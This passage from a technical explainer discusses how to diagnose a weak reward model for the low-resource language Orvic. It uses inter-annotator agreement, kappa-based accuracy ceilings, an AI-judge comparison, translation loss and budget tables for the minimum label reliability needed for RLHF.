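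The test set has no obvious faults, and always picking the longer answer scores 50%. Orvic has no ready-made positive control, so the team moves on to the AI judge. Reading English translations, the judge matches 305 of the 500 labels, or 61%. Random guessing would match at least that many less than once in a million tries. The judge's nine-point lead over the reward model also looks real, because the margin of error on the difference is about six points if their mistakes are unrelated.

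Next, a second native speaker labels the same 500 pairs. The two speakers agree on 58% of them, so κ is 0.16 and the accuracy ceiling lies between 58% and 70%. Because of sampling error, the 95% interval for agreement is 53.7% to 62.3%, so κ could be between 0.07 and 0.25 and the ceiling between 54% and 75%. These figures assume that the answers appeared in random order, which keeps the labels balanced.

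The judge agrees with the labels 61% of the time, which is more often than the second speaker does but still within the range for the ceiling. So the labels contain a signal that the reward model has not learned. Either the reward model handles Orvic too poorly or 3,000 pairs are too few.

To find out whether the reward model has too few pairs or reads Orvic too poorly, the team trains the same model on English translations of the same 3,000 pairs. If accuracy rises to about 59%, there were enough pairs and the Orvic text was the obstacle. If it stays near 52%, too few pairs is the likelier cause, since the judge's results already showed that the translations keep the signal. The two causes overlap somewhat, because a model that reads a language poorly needs more pairs to learn the same preference. A positive control, which a native speaker could write in a few days, would help confirm that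 the model reads Orvic too poorly.

A learning curve is another way to test for too few pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on smaller and larger parts of MultiPref, and repeated its main comparisons 30 times with different training and test sets. In Orvic, though, the curve would be hard to see. If the margin over chance grows with the square root of the number of pairs, as it roughly does for simple models when the signal is weak, halving the data would lower accuracy from 52% to 51.4%, a drop too small to detect with a test set of 500 pairs.

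Suppose the two speakers had agreed on only 51% of pairs and the AI judge had also scored 51%. The 95% interval for agreement would be 46.6% to 55.4%, κ would be between −0.07 and 0.11, and the ceiling could be from 50% to 66%. These results would cast doubt on the labels themselves, but they wouldn't show that the labels carry no signal.

The repeated pairs are the most useful evidence here. If speakers each repeat 85% of their own choices but disagree with each other 49% of the time, τ is 0.68. They have stable, different tastes, and the team should model them separately. If they repeat only 52% of their choices, they are mostly guessing. A high share of "no difference" verdicts would then suggest that the answers are too alike, in which case the team should change the answers before paying for more labels.

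Agreement of 51% would be less worrying if the judge had still scored 61%, because two speakers agree only 52.4% of the time when 61% of speakers favor one response in every pair.

### When causes combine

When causes act independently, their effects on the margin over chance multiply. Suppose a reward model would be right on 80% of pairs if the text and labels were sound. If translation reverses the preference in 10% of pairs and erases it in another 30%, the margin halves. If a quarter of the labels were also wrong at random before translation, the margin would halve again. The last column shows how many held-out pairs the team needs to detect the signal with 80% power.

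| Problem | Accuracy | Held-out pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15 |
| Translation loss or label noise alone | 65% | 67 |
| Both | 57.5% | about 270 |
| Both, with a model that extracts half the remaining signal | 53.75% | about 1,100 |

With all three problems, accuracy on 500 pairs would be about at the threshold for significance, so the team would miss the signal roughly half the time. Fixing one problem would raise accuracy to 57.5%, but a gain of less than four points is also hard to detect on 500 pairs, and the team might mistakenly conclude that it had fixed the wrong problem. It should also measure each problem directly, for example by checking how often native speakers accept the translated labels.

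In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), raters classified why language models' reasoning had failed, and their agreement was very low (κ = 0.093). Excluding a round of data that included two corrupted translations nearly doubled κ to 0.180, but most of the disagreement remained. The exclusion had a larger effect on another result. An AI judge had appeared to use one category 1.81 times as often as people did, and without that round the ratio fell to 1.17.

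### How reliable do labels have to be?

A team that has found a signal still has to decide whether it is strong enough to train on. The answer depends on how many pairs the team can afford and on what it could achieve without them. Let N₀ be the number of error-free pairs that RLHF would need to match the best alternative. If n is the number of training pairs, the lowest useful reliability is

$$\kappa_{\min} = \frac{N_0}{n}$$

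The formula follows from the earlier result that noisy labels are worth (1 − 2η)² as much as clean ones, which equals κ when mistakes are uniform. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give it some theoretical support. For a DPO loss corrected for noise, they prove that the error in the learned policy is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. Keeping this bound constant as noise rises requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy with a known noise rate, and it gives an upper limit on the error, so a real language model may need more or fewer pairs than the formula suggests.

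The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- Each pair has a better answer, and every label has the same independent chance of being wrong.
- The model can read the language, and translation has not damaged the pairs.
- Language models write the answers at negligible cost, and each pair gets one label.
- The team spends its whole budget on labels and keeps 500 pairs for testing.
- A label costs $1 for a quick choice (about two and a half minutes at $25 an hour) or $5 for a careful one.
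- RLHF needs 500 clean pairs to match a weak alternative and 2,000 to match a strong one.

Each cell in the last two columns gives the minimum κ, followed by the share of labels that must be right.

| Budget | Cost per label | Training pairs | Weak alternative | Strong alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1 | 4,500 | 0.11 (67%) | 0.44 (83%) |
| $5,000 | $5 | 500 | 1.00 (100%) | Impossible |
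| $50,000 | $1 | 49,500 | 0.01 (55%) | 0.04 (60%) |
| $50,000 | $5 | 9,500 | 0.05 (61%) | 0.21 (73%) |

The minimum κ ranges from 0.01 to 1, so no single cut-off works for every team. Gao and colleagues list published noise rates of 15% to about 41% in widely used preference data, which correspond to a κ of 0.49 to 0.03 under the same assumptions. A team with $5,000 and a strong alternative would need labels near the low-noise end of that range.

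The lowest κ values in the table are unsafe targets. At a κ of 0.01, even a slight shared preference for longer answers could outweigh the real signal, and confirming such a low κ from agreement alone would take more than the whole budget. Having many pairs also doesn't justify tuning the policy much harder. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the policy's permitted drift from the starting model should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

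The thresholds of 500 and 2,000 clean pairs are illustrative, because no study has measured N₀ for a low-resource language. A team could estimate it in English by tuning the same model on larger and larger sets of carefully checked pairs until the result matches the alternative. That estimate would be too low if the model is worse at the target language than at English. If translation loss halves the margin, N₀ quadruples.

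The choice of alternative also changes N₀. In Norwegian, the AI-judge training that Samuel and colleagues used would be a stronger competitor on fluency than supervised tuning on translated answers, and it needs no local preference labels. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) trained part of an AI judge on English labels only. The judge's performance in other languages levelled off after 20 to 30% of the English data, so it doesn't need many English labels.

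Other methods reduce the number of local pairs that preference tuning needs. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) trains a model on several languages so that it can adapt to a new one from few pairs. With models of 270 million and 7 billion parameters, this method did substantially better than ordinary RLHF and DPO in low-resource settings.

With a κ of 0.16, the 3,000 Orvic training pairs are equivalent to about 480 clean ones, just short of the 500 needed to match a weak alternative. The interval for κ gives a range of about 220 to 740. Matching a strong alternative would take 12,500 pairs. In the version with 51% agreement, even the top of the interval gives only about 320 clean pairs. If the assumptions hold, the team doesn't need to determine whether those labels carry a signal, because any signal would be too weak to justify training on a dataset of that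 size.

AI labels may be better value than human labels for Orvic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that they often cost 10 to 100 times less. A κ of 0.16 implies that individual speakers pick the better answer 70% of the time. A judge that matches their labels 61% of the time would then be right on about 77% of pairs, and each of its labels would be worth nearly two of a speaker's. But given the sampling error in the 61% alone, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 67% to 88%. The judge's mistakes are also more likely than the speakers' to follow a pattern, so the team should keep the speakers' 500 pairs for testing.
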